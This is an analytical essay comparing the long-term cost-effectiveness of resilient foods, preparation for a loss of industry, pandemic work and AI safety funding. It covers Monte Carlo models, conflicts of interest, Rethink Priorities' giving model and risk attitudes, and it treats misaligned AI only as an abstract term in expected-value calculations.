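An extreme solar storm, nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere or a coordinated cyber attack could shut down power grids around the world. Farms depend on industry for fertiliser and transport, and stored food would probably run out before anyone could restore the grid. The programme in the 2021 study would help people live without industry in the meantime. It includes a backup network of 10 large shortwave radio stations and 4,000 receivers, which would cost about $5 million. Even without motor vehicles, 80% of the world's population would be within a day's journey of a receiver. Researchers would also test instructions for tasks such as treating water and making farm tools, and governments would plan where to move people who couldn't get food or water.

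Resilient foods are meant for a different disaster, a full-scale nuclear war whose smoke could block the sun for five to ten years. Most machines would still work, but crops would fail, and the world stores only about half a year's food. People could grow mushrooms on plant matter, farm seaweed, turn plant fibre into sugar or feed natural gas to bacteria that produce protein. The money would pay for research and planning now, so that production could grow quickly after the disaster.

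Both studies value a programme by multiplying four inputs:

share of humanity's future saved = (yearly chance of the catastrophe) × (years the preparations last) × (share of the future lost if it happens) × (share of that loss the programme prevents)

They do the same for smaller disasters, which cut industry or food production by about a tenth, and divide the total by the programme's cost. A catastrophe with a 10% chance of permanently ending civilisation counts as a loss of 10% of the future. Less severe lasting damage also counts, for example if survivors' values become worse.

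Each study has two versions with different inputs. Denkenberger supplied most of the inputs for one version, and took some from a poll or survey. Sandberg, then at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, supplied the inputs for the other. The averages were:

| | Loss of industry, model 1 (Denkenberger and poll) | Loss of industry, model 2 (Sandberg) | Resilient foods, survey model | Resilient foods, expert model (Sandberg) |
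|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of the programme | $30 million | $50 million | $80 million | $40 million |
| Years the preparations last | 25 | 20 | 20 | 75 |
| Yearly chance of the global catastrophe | 0.3% | 0.09% | 0.6% | 0.5% |
| Share of the future lost | 16% | 7% | 42% | 7% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 40% | 3% | 30% | 20% |
| Yearly chance of a smaller disaster | 3% | 0.4% | 3% | 0.9% |
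| Share of the future lost | 13% | 0.03% | 13% | 0.03% |
| Share of that loss prevented | 12% | 5% | 30% | 30% |

(For the 0.03% in model 2, the text of the study gives 0.4%, but the study's range for this input and its results both fit 0.03%.)

In the expert model of resilient foods, nearly all the benefit comes from scenarios involving nuclear war. Multiplying the model's averages gives 0.5% × 75 × 7% × 20%, so $40 million would save about 0.5% of humanity's future.

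The models also account for moral hazard, the danger that a backup plan makes people less careful. Denkenberger and colleagues estimated this from the Cold War. When scientists warned of a nuclear winter, the expected death toll rose roughly tenfold, and the superpowers cut their arsenals by about 20%. The researchers estimated that this reduced potential damage by about 10%, because the warheads removed would have hit less populated targets. A rise of about 1,000% in expected harm therefore led to a 10% fall in potential damage, which suggests that a backup food supply would lose about 1% of its value to moral hazard. They used 4% in the survey model to allow for error, and Sandberg used 0.4%.

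### How the models value AI safety

For AI safety, Denkenberger and colleagues adapted a model by the Oxford Prioritisation Project, Cotton-Barratt and Daniel Dewey. Their changes roughly doubled the estimated value of AI safety work. With the average inputs from the 2022 study, the calculation goes as follows:

- The chance of an existential catastrophe from AI in the next century is about 5.4%. This combines two estimates. One starts with a total existential risk of 16% and attributes 26% of it to AI, and the other puts AI risk directly at 8%. The first gets two-thirds of the weight.
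- About 500 researchers will work on AI safety by the time dangerous systems arrive. Doubling their work would avert another 3% of the bad outcomes, an average of 0.006% for each added researcher.
- Returns are logarithmic, so the first added researcher achieves about 1.4 times that average.
- Someone who joins today also attracts others, and eventually adds 2.3 researchers to the field, including themselves.
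- A researcher costs $6 million over a career.

Multiplied together, these figures imply that one career reduces existential risk by about 0.001 percentage points and costs $6 million. Five hundred such careers cost $3 billion, the studies' spending baseline. When the studies compare an alternative with "the next dollar" for AI safety, that dollar is one spent on top of the $3 billion.

The worked example assumed that doubling the effort on AI safety averts about 7% of AI risk. If the newcomer used 3% instead and left the assumptions about pandemics unchanged, pandemic work would do 5.8 times as much good as AI work, up from 2.5 times. Denkenberger and colleagues were very unsure of the 3% figure and gave a range from 0.1% to 10%. Even at 10%, pandemic work would do 1.7 times as much good.

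### What the simulations found

Nearly every input is a range, so the researchers used a Monte Carlo simulation. A computer drew a random value for each input from its range, calculated the result, and repeated this 32,000 times. The confidence that an alternative beats AI safety is the share of runs in which the alternative does more good per dollar.

The table below gives these confidences. Those for resilient foods come from the published version of *Long term cost-effectiveness of resilient foods for global catastrophes*. The figure in brackets is the average good done per dollar, as a multiple of the average for AI safety.

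| | First dollar | Average dollar of the programme | Last dollar of the programme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of industry, model 1 | Over 99% (5,000) | 95% (100) | 88% (20) |
| Loss of industry, model 2 | 99% (20) | 76% (0.2) | 50% (0.05) |
| Resilient foods, survey model | 98% (400) | 92% (20) | 84% (6) |
| Resilient foods, expert model | 99% (100) | 97% (10) | 93% (4) |

The "first dollar" is the next one a donor could have given when the researchers were writing. The last dollar is roughly the 30 millionth in model 1, the 50 millionth in model 2 and the 100 millionth for resilient foods.

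The advantage shrinks because the researchers assume logarithmic returns, so a dollar's value falls in inverse proportion to the money already spent. People had spent less than $100,000 on preparing for a loss of industry. Raising that to $30 million is a 300-fold increase, which cuts an advantage of 5,000 times to about 17, close to the published 20. The same $30 million would hardly change the value of the next dollar for AI safety, because it would add only 1% to spending of $3 billion.

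An intervention can beat AI safety in most draws and still do less good on average. In model 2, the average dollar spent preparing for a loss of industry beats AI safety in 76% of draws but does only a fifth as much good on average, because AI safety has a small chance of doing an enormous amount of good. Denkenberger and colleagues consider the percentages of draws more robust than the ratios of averages, which extreme draws can change a lot. There are signs of this in the expert model of resilient foods, where multiplying the average inputs by hand makes the programme about 75 times as cost-effective as AI safety, while the simulation puts the ratio at 10. But a donor who wants to do the most expected good still needs the averages, even though they are unstable. That donor would favour AI safety over the last dollar of preparation in model 2, which beats AI safety in 50% of draws, because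 AI safety does 20 times as much good on average.

### Why AI safety could still deserve more money in total

When Denkenberger and colleagues posted the 2021 study online before submitting it to a journal, they wrote that AI safety was more important overall and should receive more money in total. This is consistent with their results because, with logarithmic returns, an alternative that starts out 100 times as cost-effective as AI safety loses that advantage once spending on the alternative has grown 100-fold.

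We can use the last dollar of each programme to estimate how much money the alternative could take before AI safety became the better choice. In the expert model, for example, the 100 millionth dollar does 4 times as much good as a dollar for AI safety, so the advantage would last until spending reached about $400 million:

| | Last dollar of the programme | Good done by that dollar, relative to AI safety | Spending at which the advantage is gone |
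|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of industry, model 1 | 30 millionth | 20 | $600 million |
| Loss of industry, model 2 | 50 millionth | 0.05 | $2.5 million |
| Resilient foods, survey model | 100 millionth | 6 | $600 million |
| Resilient foods, expert model | 100 millionth | 4 | $400 million |

These are rough estimates. Starting from the first dollar instead gives lower totals, such as $100 million in the expert model, because the published ratios don't follow the curve exactly. The larger totals also depend on useful projects continuing well beyond the programmes in the studies. Even so, all the totals are well below $3 billion, so AI safety should get the most money in every version. The pattern is the same as in the worked example, where AI should get 78 of the 100 units but the next unit should go to pandemics.

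In the short run, though, Denkenberger and colleagues thought resilient foods should receive more money than AI safety, because a nuclear war could happen at any time and funders could quickly hire people already working on related technologies, such as turning plant fibre into biofuel. They therefore recommended spending most of the $100 million within a few years. They estimated that AI safety was receiving about $10 million a year at the time.

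### Who supplied the judgements

Denkenberger and Tieman, two of the four authors, belong to ALLFED, the organisation that works on both programmes. A favourable result helps ALLFED raise money. The four point out that two of them have also published on AI safety, but this doesn't remove the conflict of interest.

The survey on resilient foods has the same problem. ALLFED sent it to 32 researchers who study global catastrophes, and eight replied. Two of the eight had co-written the study, and four were affiliated with ALLFED. Denkenberger and colleagues acknowledge that these respondents may have overestimated both the harm from nuclear war and the value of their own work. They also admit the wording favoured resilient foods. For example, one question asked what percentage of the harm the work would mitigate, which assumes that it would mitigate some.

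The poll on the loss of industry took place at an effective altruism conference in San Francisco in 2018, right after a presentation on the subject. The audience chose from broad ranges, and half of them said that a global loss of industry would destroy between 10% and 100% of humanity's future. The researchers recorded all of these answers as 30%, whether the person meant 10% or 90%.

Sandberg's versions don't use the poll or the survey, so comparing results shows how much those sources matter. For resilient foods, his inputs give lower average ratios than the survey but greater confidence. For the loss of industry, they reduce the average advantage by a factor of about 250 at the first dollar and 400 at the last. Much of this reduction arises because the audience's answers imply that $30 million would prevent 40% of the long-term harm, while Sandberg expected his programme to prevent 3%.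 He also gave ALLFED's work so far much less credit, because he put more weight on scenarios in which communications fail.

Sandberg was also a co-author, so his figures are not an independent check. But his doubts about the loss of industry count for more than a critic's would, because he had no obvious reason to be pessimistic about the project.

### The chance that civilisation never recovers

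The results depend most on how much of its future humanity would lose if civilisation collapsed, which nobody can know from experience. Denkenberger and colleagues give several reasons why civilisation might not recover. Survivors would have fewer easily accessible fossil fuels and minerals than earlier societies did, and the climate might be less stable than it has been for the last 10,000 years. During a long collapse, an asteroid or a large volcanic eruption could also kill the survivors. Even if civilisation did recover, the trauma might make people more likely to accept a permanent global dictatorship.

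The inputs are pessimistic compared with Ord's estimate that nuclear war carries an existential risk of 0.1% a century. A yearly chance of 0.5% amounts to about a 39% chance of nuclear war over a hundred years. If a nuclear war reduces the value of the future by 7%, as Sandberg assumes, the existential risk is about 2.8% a century. In the survey model, it is about 19%.

Part of this gap comes from different definitions. The studies count any lasting damage to humanity's prospects, while Ord treats some of the same effects as nuclear war making other risks worse. But using Ord's estimates changes the result. If we scale the expert model to his 0.1% for nuclear war and 10% for AI, the first dollar spent on resilient foods is only about twice as cost-effective as AI safety, and the last dollar is about a twelfth as cost-effective. A donor who shares Ord's views might fund a small first project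 but not the whole programme.

The two sets of inputs differ even more for smaller disasters. The survey respondents thought that suddenly losing a tenth of the world's food would reduce the value of humanity's future by 13%, more than 400 times Sandberg's estimate of 0.03%. In the survey model, smaller disasters contribute about as much to the case for resilient foods as nuclear war does. That is hard to accept, because it means a shock that left most people alive and most governments standing would be nearly as bad for the long-term future as a collapse of global industry. A regional food crisis could lead to a nuclear war, as Denkenberger and colleagues suggest, but a 13% loss through that route seems very high.

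There is also a case for resilient foods that doesn't depend on the far future. Denkenberger and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that preparing for the smaller disasters alone would save lives for $0.20 to $400 each. Their own model of AI safety gives $16 to $12,000 per life, counting only people alive at the time of the catastrophe, and they put GiveWell's estimates for global health at $900 to $7,000. The estimate for resilient foods still depends on judgements about rare disasters, but not on whether civilisation would recover from them.

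### What the sensitivity tests covered

To test their conclusions, Denkenberger and colleagues moved inputs to the pessimistic ends of their ranges until AI safety did more good on average than the first dollar for the alternative. In the loss-of-industry study, they had to change seven inputs in model 1 and four in model 2. For resilient foods, they had to change three in the survey model and five in the expert model. They call the results robust because several inputs would have to be wrong at once.

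The test is less demanding, however, when the ranges it uses are narrow. Sandberg put the loss from a full-scale nuclear war between 5% and 10% of humanity's future, so the most pessimistic value the test could use was 5%, not much below his average of 7%. To match Ord's 0.1% per century, the loss would have to be about 0.25%. Confident experts give narrow ranges, which make a model look robust. The researchers note that this is probably one reason the expert model needed five changes and the survey model only three.

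They also never varied the inputs for AI safety, because the Oxford Prioritisation Project had already discussed the uncertainties in that model, so half of the comparison went untested. For example, the 2022 study chose a total existential risk of 16% partly because it agreed with Ord's figure, but attributed only 26% of it to AI, while Ord attributes about 60%. Using Ord's 10% estimate of AI risk instead of the model's 5.4% would nearly double the value of AI safety work. But the model also counts the extra researchers that each newcomer attracts without counting their salaries, which exaggerates the value of AI safety by up to a factor of 2.3, so the two corrections roughly cancel out.

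The confidences also leave out the chance that the models are wrong. Denkenberger and colleagues say so clearly, calling uncertainty about the long-run future the dominant problem and writing that it "significantly reduces our overall confidence". Their summary of the study on ALLFED's website omits this warning. In it, they report at least 84% confidence that resilient foods are the better investment and conclude that these foods should be a top priority. A reader could easily take 84% as the chance that the claim is true, when it is the chance that the claim is true if the model is right.

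### What has changed since the studies

Several of the inputs are now out of date. The 2021 study described existing AI as generally able to do only one specific task, such as playing *Jeopardy!* The studies used an estimate of about 500 AI safety researchers by the time dangerous systems arrived, with 1,000 at the top of the range. In September 2025 the field had about 1,100 staff, though only about 600 did technical work. The 2022 study put philanthropic funding at about $10 million a year, but it reached about $570 million in 2025 and may reach $1.85 billion in 2026. Together, those two years would come to about four-fifths of the $3 billion baseline.

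More spending on AI safety makes the next dollar there less valuable, and a higher AI risk makes it more valuable. The next table multiplies each of them by five, which means an AI risk of about 27% or total spending of $15 billion. The entries are the average good done per dollar by the alternative, as a multiple of AI safety, for the first and last dollars of each programme:

| First dollar / last dollar | Published | AI risk five times higher | AI safety spending five times higher |
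|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of industry, model 1 | 5,000 / 20 | 1,000 / 4 | 25,000 / 100 |
| Loss of industry, model 2 | 20 / 0.05 | 4 / 0.01 | 100 / 0.25 |
| Resilient foods, survey model | 400 / 6 | 80 / 1.2 | 2,000 / 30 |
| Resilient foods, expert model | 100 / 4 | 20 / 0.8 | 500 / 20 |

The first dollar spent on the alternative still does more good than a dollar spent on AI safety in every case. With the higher AI risk, however, a dollar spent on AI safety does more good than the last dollar spent on the alternative in the expert model, and almost as much in the survey model. If AI risk and AI safety spending are both five times higher, the two changes cancel out and the ratios are the same as those published.

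The confidence levels change proportionally less than the ratios. If the spread of each estimate stays the same, making the AI risk five times higher lowers the confidence for the last dollar of resilient foods from 84% to about 66% in the survey model, and from 93% to about 77% in the expert model. In model 2 of the loss-of-industry study, it falls from 50% to about 25%.

If AI risk is very high, the alternatives are also worth less, because a backup food supply is of no lasting use if AI later destroys humanity. Denkenberger and colleagues leave this out by treating the two catastrophes as if they happened in separate universes, a simplification they acknowledge. If we instead multiply the chances of surviving each catastrophe, changing only the size of the AI risk, AI safety beats even the first dollar spent on resilient foods only when that risk is above about 85% in the expert model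 or 96% in the survey model.

Shorter timelines matter more for people with moderate views. Sandberg assumed that research on resilient foods would stay useful for 75 years on average. If transformative AI arrives in 12 years, in line with Ord's median, and either destroys humanity or makes the preparations unnecessary, the benefit shrinks by a factor of about six. In the expert model, the first dollar spent on resilient foods then goes from 100 times as cost-effective as AI safety to 16 times, and the last dollar becomes less cost-effective than AI safety. The survey model uses only 20 years, so the advantage there falls by less than half.

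The yearly chance of nuclear war may have risen now that the last US–Russian arms treaty has expired. If it has doubled, so has the advantage of resilient foods in the expert model. But others have already given to resilient foods, so another dollar now does less good. If total spending has grown from $1 million to $10 million, for example, the next dollar does a tenth as much good. The 98% and 99% confidences in the 2022 study are therefore little help to a donor who doesn't know how much others have given since.

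### The price of a fixed cut in existential risk

The Unjournal, which publishes evaluations of research, chose *Long Term Cost-Effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* as its first subject (david_reinstein, 2023, *Unjournal's 1st eval is up*). *Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Taylor, 2023) summarised the evaluations, and *Authors' response to Unjournal evaluations* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2023) replied to them. One evaluator objected that the study didn't include doing nothing as an option for comparison. This criticism is fair, because resilient foods could be better value than AI safety and still not be worth the money if both were poor value.

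One way to answer the objection is to compare what each programme costs per unit of existential risk removed with what a funder is willing to pay. In their response, the researchers cited an estimate from Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) that its last dollar would reduce existential risk at a cost of $200 trillion per world saved, or $20 billion for each reduction of 0.01 percentage points.

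The ranges below give both studies' results in the same unit, with saving 0.01% of humanity's future counted as removing 0.01 percentage points of existential risk. They run from the 95th to the 5th percentile, so they leave out the most extreme draws.

| | Cost of removing 0.01 percentage points of existential risk |
|---|---|
| AI safety, 2021 study | $20 million to $12.5 billion |
| AI safety, 2022 study | $10 million to $5 billion |
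| Loss of industry, model 1 | $33,000 to $250 million |
| Loss of industry, model 2 | $12.5 million to $1 billion |
| Resilient foods, survey model | $50,000 to $50 million |
| Resilient foods, expert model | $125,000 to $3.3 million |

The prices for the alternatives are averages over each whole programme. Every range is below $20 billion, so a funder who trusted these models and used Open Philanthropy's figure as a limit would pay for everything in the table. All of this work may be a bargain, or the models may be too optimistic. We can't tell which from this comparison, because the limit is the same kind of uncertain estimate.

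We can update these prices by applying the worked example's assumption, that 10% more money cuts any of these risks by 1% of its size, to spending in 2026. For AI safety, an extra $185 million would remove 0.1 percentage points from a 10% risk, or 0.01 points for about $18.5 million. The same 0.01-point reduction costs at least $5 million for pandemics, given a 3% risk and at least $150 million of philanthropic funding, and about $45 million for nuclear war, given Ord's 0.1% risk and $45 million of funding. These figures treat one year of philanthropy as each field's entire effort, so they are probably too low, especially for pandemics and nuclear war, where governments spend billions. Their ranking is more useful than the amounts, but it depends on the risks being equally tractable.

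The $250 billion biosecurity programme that Thorstad examined would cost much more per unit of risk reduction. It would cut biological risk by 1% in relative terms, which is 0.03 percentage points if the risk is 3%, at a cost of about $83 billion per 0.01 points. Denkenberger and colleagues compared their results with a similar biosecurity estimate and found biosecurity far less cost-effective than AI safety, but added that the biosecurity estimate was very conservative.

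The two prices for pandemics differ by a factor of more than 16,000, even though both use the same 3% risk. The lower price is for adding $15 million to a small philanthropic field that may still have cheap opportunities, while the higher is for a $250 billion programme that would spend most of its money long after those opportunities had gone. Prices are therefore useful for choosing between risks only if they are measured at the same point in each field's spending. Open Philanthropy's $20 billion is the price it expects to face when it gives its last dollar, so a donor deciding where to put the next dollar should expect to find much cheaper opportunities.

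## How uncertainty, values and personal fit change the choice

Uncertainty alone is not a good reason to give a little to work on every risk. Many donors do this because published estimates of what the next dollar achieves differ by factors of hundreds or thousands.

Take a donor with ten units to give. The donor is sure that a unit of AI work adds 0.011 percentage points to the chance of survival, but thinks a unit of pandemic work is equally likely to add 0.007 or 0.047. The average for pandemics is still 0.027, as in the worked example. If returns are constant, the gains in percentage points are:

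| | If pandemic work does little | If pandemic work does a lot | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| All ten units to pandemics | 0.07 | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Five units to each | 0.09 | 0.29 | 0.19 |
| All ten units to AI | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Splitting the money makes the result more predictable, but each unit moved to AI lowers the expected gain in the chance of survival by 0.016 points. A donor who maximises expected value therefore moves none. Savers diversify because losing half their money would hurt them more than gaining the same amount would help. That reason doesn't apply here, because the second 0.1-point rise in the chance of survival is worth as much as the first.

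There are better reasons to spread effort. The most common is falling returns, which would eventually lead the donor to put some units into AI. *How should risk and ambiguity affect our charitable giving* argues that dislike of risk and dislike of unknown odds can each justify dividing money between charities. Donors may also be undecided between moral views that favour different causes, or may want to learn which field is better before they commit.

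Rethink Priorities gave several of these reasons in May 2026, when it launched a pooled fund that spreads donations across causes. It also argued that its models are inevitably imperfect and that humility is a reason to diversify. The models are inevitably imperfect, but the ten-unit example shows that this alone isn't a reason to diversify.

### Rethink Priorities' cross-cause model

The new fund divides donations among eight existing funds for global health, animal welfare and catastrophic risks. Rethink Priorities already had a cross-cause model from 2023, which could rank options, but Rethink Priorities' *Building Giving Portfolios* explains that nobody designed it to split a sum of money. The 2026 model does this by scoring each fund under several worldviews, which are sets of moral and factual assumptions. The score for each of a fund's effects is:

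score = moral weight × sum over time periods of (size of the effect in that period × weight on that period)

The model gives the next block of money to the fund with the best score, lowers that fund's score to allow for diminishing returns, and repeats this until the money runs out.

Rethink Priorities' *How the Donor Compass model works* runs the model for a donor who cares only about humans and gives effects more than 500 years away a tenth of their full weight. The "upside-sceptical" column is for a donor with the same values who distrusts the most optimistic simulations. This donor gives outcomes full weight up to the 97.5th percentile, then rapidly less, reaching zero by the 99.9th.

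| Fund | Risk-neutral score | Upside-sceptical score |
|---|---|---|
| Sentinel Bio (biosecurity) | 11.2 × 10³⁰ | −0.52 × 10³⁰ |
| Nuclear fund | 11.1 × 10³⁰ | −0.52 × 10³⁰ |
| AI fund | 1.1 × 10³⁰ | −27.1 × 10³⁰ |
| GiveWell (global health) | 20,024 | 19,796 |

The risk-neutral donor gives all of the first $10 million to biosecurity, because its score is 1% higher than the nuclear fund's. With $100 million, the donor gives 60% to biosecurity and 40% to nuclear risk because of diminishing returns. The sceptical donor gives $10 million to GiveWell and nothing to any of the three catastrophic-risk funds, because for this donor their possible harms outweigh their possible benefits.

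The AI fund's score is especially sensitive to its best outcomes. Discounting the top 2.5% of outcomes lowers it by about 28 × 10³⁰, roughly 25 times its original value, so the score is positive only because of outcomes with less than a 1 in 40 chance.

These scores are weak evidence about which risk should come first. Biosecurity and nuclear risk score almost the same in the model, but Ord thinks engineered pandemics are about 33 times as likely as nuclear war to cause an existential catastrophe. Rethink Priorities' *Methodology* warns that nobody knows how to divide extinction risk among AI, biology and nuclear weapons, and that small changes in that split can shift much of the budget. Rethink Priorities has also received grants from Longview, which runs the nuclear and AI funds, though Rethink Priorities says it assesses them independently.

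In the model, moral uncertainty can lead a donor to split money between charities. Suppose a donor gives the sceptical worldview 80% credence and the risk-neutral one 20%. If the donor divides $10 million between the worldviews in those proportions and gives each share to the charity that scores best under that worldview, GiveWell gets $8 million and Sentinel Bio $2 million. If the donor averages the scores instead, Sentinel Bio gets everything, because a fifth of 10³¹ is still far more than 20,000. The published explanation of this result leaves out the sceptical worldview's huge negative scores, but including them doesn't change it, since 20% of 11.2 is more than 80% of 0.52. Rethink Priorities doesn't know which method is right, so it takes a weighted average of the allocations that six methods produce.

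### Three attitudes to risk

Someone who maximises expected value would take a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people over a 99% chance of saving ten, because the averages are 12 lives and 9.9. Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* distinguishes three attitudes that might lead people to choose differently:

- Aversion to the worst outcomes gives extra weight to the worst states of the world. A person with this attitude might try to save 900 people with a 1% chance of success, even though the average is only 9 lives, because letting 900 people die would be so bad.
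- Difference-making aversion gives extra weight to the possibility that one's own action achieves nothing or does harm. It favours saving the ten.
- Ambiguity aversion gives extra weight to the worst plausible estimates when the probabilities themselves are unknown.

In 2023 Laura Duffy of Rethink Priorities tested these attitudes on twelve hypothetical existential-risk projects, each costing $100 million. She counted benefits only over the next 120 to 180 years. Four of the projects show the pattern:

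| Project | Chance of lowering risk | Chance of raising risk | Cut in risk per $1 billion if it succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large and reliable (scenario 7) | 81% | 9% | 0.05 to 0.15 points |
| Long shot (scenario 9) | 11% | 9% | 0.5 to 1.5 points |
| Large but erratic (scenario 8) | 50% | 41% | 0.05 to 0.15 points |
| Small and reliable (scenario 4) | 81% | 9% | 0.005 to 0.05 points |

The next table converts Duffy's scores, which she published as powers of ten, into approximate benefits per $1,000. The first column is in years of healthy life. The others adjust for risk in different ways, so comparisons across columns mean little. Duffy modelled difference-making aversion in two ways, giving outcomes extra weight according to either their rank from worst to best or how bad they are.

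| Project | Expected value | Difference-making (by rank) | Difference-making (by size) | Ambiguity aversion (higher level) | Aversion to the worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large and reliable | 840 | −16 | 100 | 630 | 130 |
| Long shot | 810 | −500 | −500 | −400 | 130 |
| Large but erratic | 420 | −130 | −100 | 160 | 60 |
| Small and reliable | 190 | 2 | 30 | 130 | 25 |

By expected value, the long shot is almost as good as the large, reliable project. Under difference-making aversion, it is the worst of the four and worse than doing nothing, even at the low levels of aversion used in the table. Both projects have a 9% chance of backfiring, but the long shot could do much more damage, and it has an 80% chance of no effect. With the rank-based method, even the large, reliable project scores below zero, and the small one ranks first.

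By itself, aversion to the worst outcomes barely changes the ranking. But when Duffy adds the higher level of ambiguity aversion, the long shot's score again falls below zero, to about −60, while the large, reliable project still scores about 100.

The inputs are guesses, and the long shot might cut risk by more than existential-risk researchers usually think a project can. Still, the pattern can help people choose projects within a field. Clatterbuck (2024), in *Cause Prioritization & Global Catastrophic Risk*, tentatively sorts some real options this way. In biosecurity, protective equipment and air filtration look good under every attitude, because they are very unlikely to cause a pandemic and they also help with ordinary diseases. Rapid vaccine technology is riskier, and collecting or engineering dangerous viruses is riskier still. In AI, she considers governance and evaluations fairly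 safe, a pause riskier because it might let reckless developers get ahead, and building new agentic abilities the riskiest.

Both fields therefore contain safe and risky work. A cautious newcomer has reason to avoid projects that could easily backfire, but no general reason to choose pandemic work over AI work.

### Who benefits from difference-making aversion

In the worked example, a unit of pandemic work has about a 1 in 3,700 chance of preventing an existential catastrophe, and a unit of AI work about 1 in 9,000. Anyone who strongly dislikes the risk of achieving nothing will avoid both. In Rethink Priorities' first study, a person who needed at least a 3% chance of saving 1,000 people before giving up the certainty of saving ten would reject every existential-risk project in the study. Someone maximizing the expected number of lives saved would need only a 1% chance.

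The main objection to this attitude is that it protects the donor from disappointment or blame but can leave everyone else at greater risk. For example, a project might prevent an extinction-level pandemic in 3 futures out of 1,000 and cause one in 1 future out of 1,000, lowering the risk from 3% to 2.8%. A donor who gives harm more than three times the weight of an equal benefit will refuse to fund it. But the project would make the same worst outcome less likely for everyone else, so caution about what happens to humanity can't justify refusing.

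A defender could reply that causing deaths is morally worse than failing to prevent them. That view is reasonable, but it concerns responsibility for harm and doesn't explain why a donor should also mind a high chance of having no effect. As the section on groups showed, people who each want to be sure of making a difference can also achieve less together.

Clatterbuck once found difference-making aversion plausible but says she is now less inclined towards it. She became more averse to ambiguity during the research, because a project's value can depend on whether its chance of success is one in a hundred thousand or one in a billion, and she had no information to tell which. A donor can sometimes address this concern by paying for better evidence.

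### The value of information

The value of information is the expected improvement in a decision from learning something before making it. For a study that would settle a question completely:

value of the study = (chance that it changes the decision) × (gain per unit when it does) × (units that depend on it)

Suppose a fund has 20 units of effort to divide between AI and pandemics, and nobody knows whether a promising way of overseeing AI systems works. There is a 20% chance that it works, in which case a unit of AI work adds 0.045 points of survival. Otherwise, a unit adds only 0.0025. The expected gain from a unit of AI work is therefore 0.011 points, so without more information the first unit should go to pandemic work, where it adds 0.027.

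A one-unit grant would pay for a study of whether the method works. If it does, AI becomes the better choice by 0.018 points a unit. With constant returns, the study is worth 0.2 × 0.018 × 20, or 0.072 points, compared with 0.027 from spending the same unit directly on pandemics. With logarithmic returns, the study is worth more, about 0.10 points, because without it the fund would divide its money and always spend some of it on the wrong risk.

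The study has to be reliable, though. If it recognised a working method 80% of the time but also gave a false positive for 10% of methods that don't work, a third of its positive results would be wrong. A positive result would raise the average value of AI work to only 0.031 points, barely above the value of pandemic work. With constant returns, the study would be worth about 0.018 points, less than doing pandemic work instead.

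A study also has no value for this choice if no result could change the decision. If AI work were worth only 0.025 points a unit even with a working method, the fund would choose pandemics whatever the study found. A donor with one unit to give should fund research only if other people will use the results, in which case a small grant can do far more good than you'd expect from its size.

Clatterbuck notes that people who dislike ambiguity have an extra reason to pay for research. Rethink Priorities estimates that only 2% of the effective altruism movement's research on priorities in 2025 compared options across causes. Rethink Priorities sells such research and seeks donations for it, so it has an interest in that figure looking low. But its model's results depend so heavily on how extinction risk is divided that better estimates could well be worth paying for.

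### When some catastrophes are worse than others

The calculation so far has assumed that every existential catastrophe is equally bad. To drop that assumption, multiply the change in a risk by how much would be lost:

value of a unit = (reduction in the chance of an outcome) × (value of a good future − value of that outcome)

Let a good future be worth 1 and extinction 0. A collapse with a 70% chance of full recovery is then worth 0.7, so preventing it saves 0.3. A lasting bad future, such as a permanent and brutal dictatorship, could be worse than extinction. If it is as bad as the good future is good, its value is −1, and preventing it saves 2. One unit of work is then worth:

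| What the work prevents | Pandemic work | AI work |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | 0.027 | 0.011 |
| A collapse with a 70% chance of recovery | 0.008 | 0.003 |
| A lasting bad future | 0.054 | 0.022 |

If pandemics would cause extinction and AI a lasting bad future, pandemic work is still slightly better. If pandemics would usually cause a collapse that people could recover from, AI work is better whether it prevents extinction or a lasting bad future. (Ord's figures already leave out collapses that humanity recovers from, so anyone using them shouldn't apply the discount a second time.)

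The chance of recovery matters far more than the immediate death toll. Pettigrew (2022), in *Effective altruism, risk, and human extinction*, puts numbers on Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everyone. If humanity could otherwise last a billion years with 10 billion people alive at any time, extinction would mean losing 10 billion billion years of life. If a war killed 99% of people but humanity recovered within 1,000 years, the loss would be less than 8,000 billion years of life, under a millionth as much. But even a 1 in 1,000 chance that the survivors never recovered would make the expected loss more than 1,000 times as large as the loss from the recovery period alone.

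Survival might also lead to a bad future. Pettigrew imagines a charity that works for a long, happy future. For every 3 units of probability it adds to that future, it adds 2 to a mediocre one and 1 to a long, miserable one, and takes 6 from early extinction. To illustrate, suppose these four outcomes are worth 100, 10, −100 and 0, in that order. The charity's net gain is then 300 + 20 − 100 = 220, so it looks good on average. A donor who gave the miserable future more than 3.2 times its normal weight would think the charity did harm.

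Pettigrew goes further and argues that morality requires this kind of caution, in which case people might do better to hasten extinction than to prevent it. He knows that many readers will find this troubling. The conclusion depends on his probabilities, and he calls the argument for them "rather speculative". A charity that made survival more likely and misery less likely would avoid the problem.

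Clatterbuck draws a more practical lesson that cautious people should pay attention to how humanity survives as well as whether it does. This could favour some AI work. Suppose that if humanity survives, there is a 90% chance of a good future worth 1 and a 10% chance of a miserable one worth −1. Survival is then worth 0.8 on average, and a unit of pandemic work is worth 0.027 × 0.8, or about 0.022. A unit of AI work that moved 0.011 points of probability from the miserable future to the good one would also be worth 0.022, although it would change the probabilities by less than half as much.

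### If other civilisations would use the same resources

There is also an argument that human extinction would be less bad than it seems. Much of the value that longtermists hope for depends on humanity's descendants settling other star systems. If other civilisations exist and would eventually reach the same systems, human extinction would leave the resources there to them. If they used those resources about as well as people would, most of the long-term value would survive.

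A misaligned AI could be different, because it might spread through space itself and keep those resources from everyone else. To see the effect, suppose that other civilisations would recover 75% of the value that humanity would have created. A fatal pandemic then costs 0.25 instead of 1, while a misaligned AI that expands and creates nothing of value still costs 1:

| | Pandemic work | AI work |
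|---|---|---|
| No other civilisations | 0.027 | 0.011 |
| Others recover 75%, and misaligned AI always expands | 0.007 | 0.011 |
| Others recover 75%, and misaligned AI expands half the time | 0.007 | 0.007 |

On these numbers, AI work goes from less than half as valuable as pandemic work to 1.6 times as valuable. If misaligned AI always expands, AI work overtakes pandemic work once other civilisations would recover more than about 60% of the value. The same reasoning weakens the case for preventing nuclear war. Within AI work, it favours preventing a misaligned system from expanding over merely preventing one from killing everybody.

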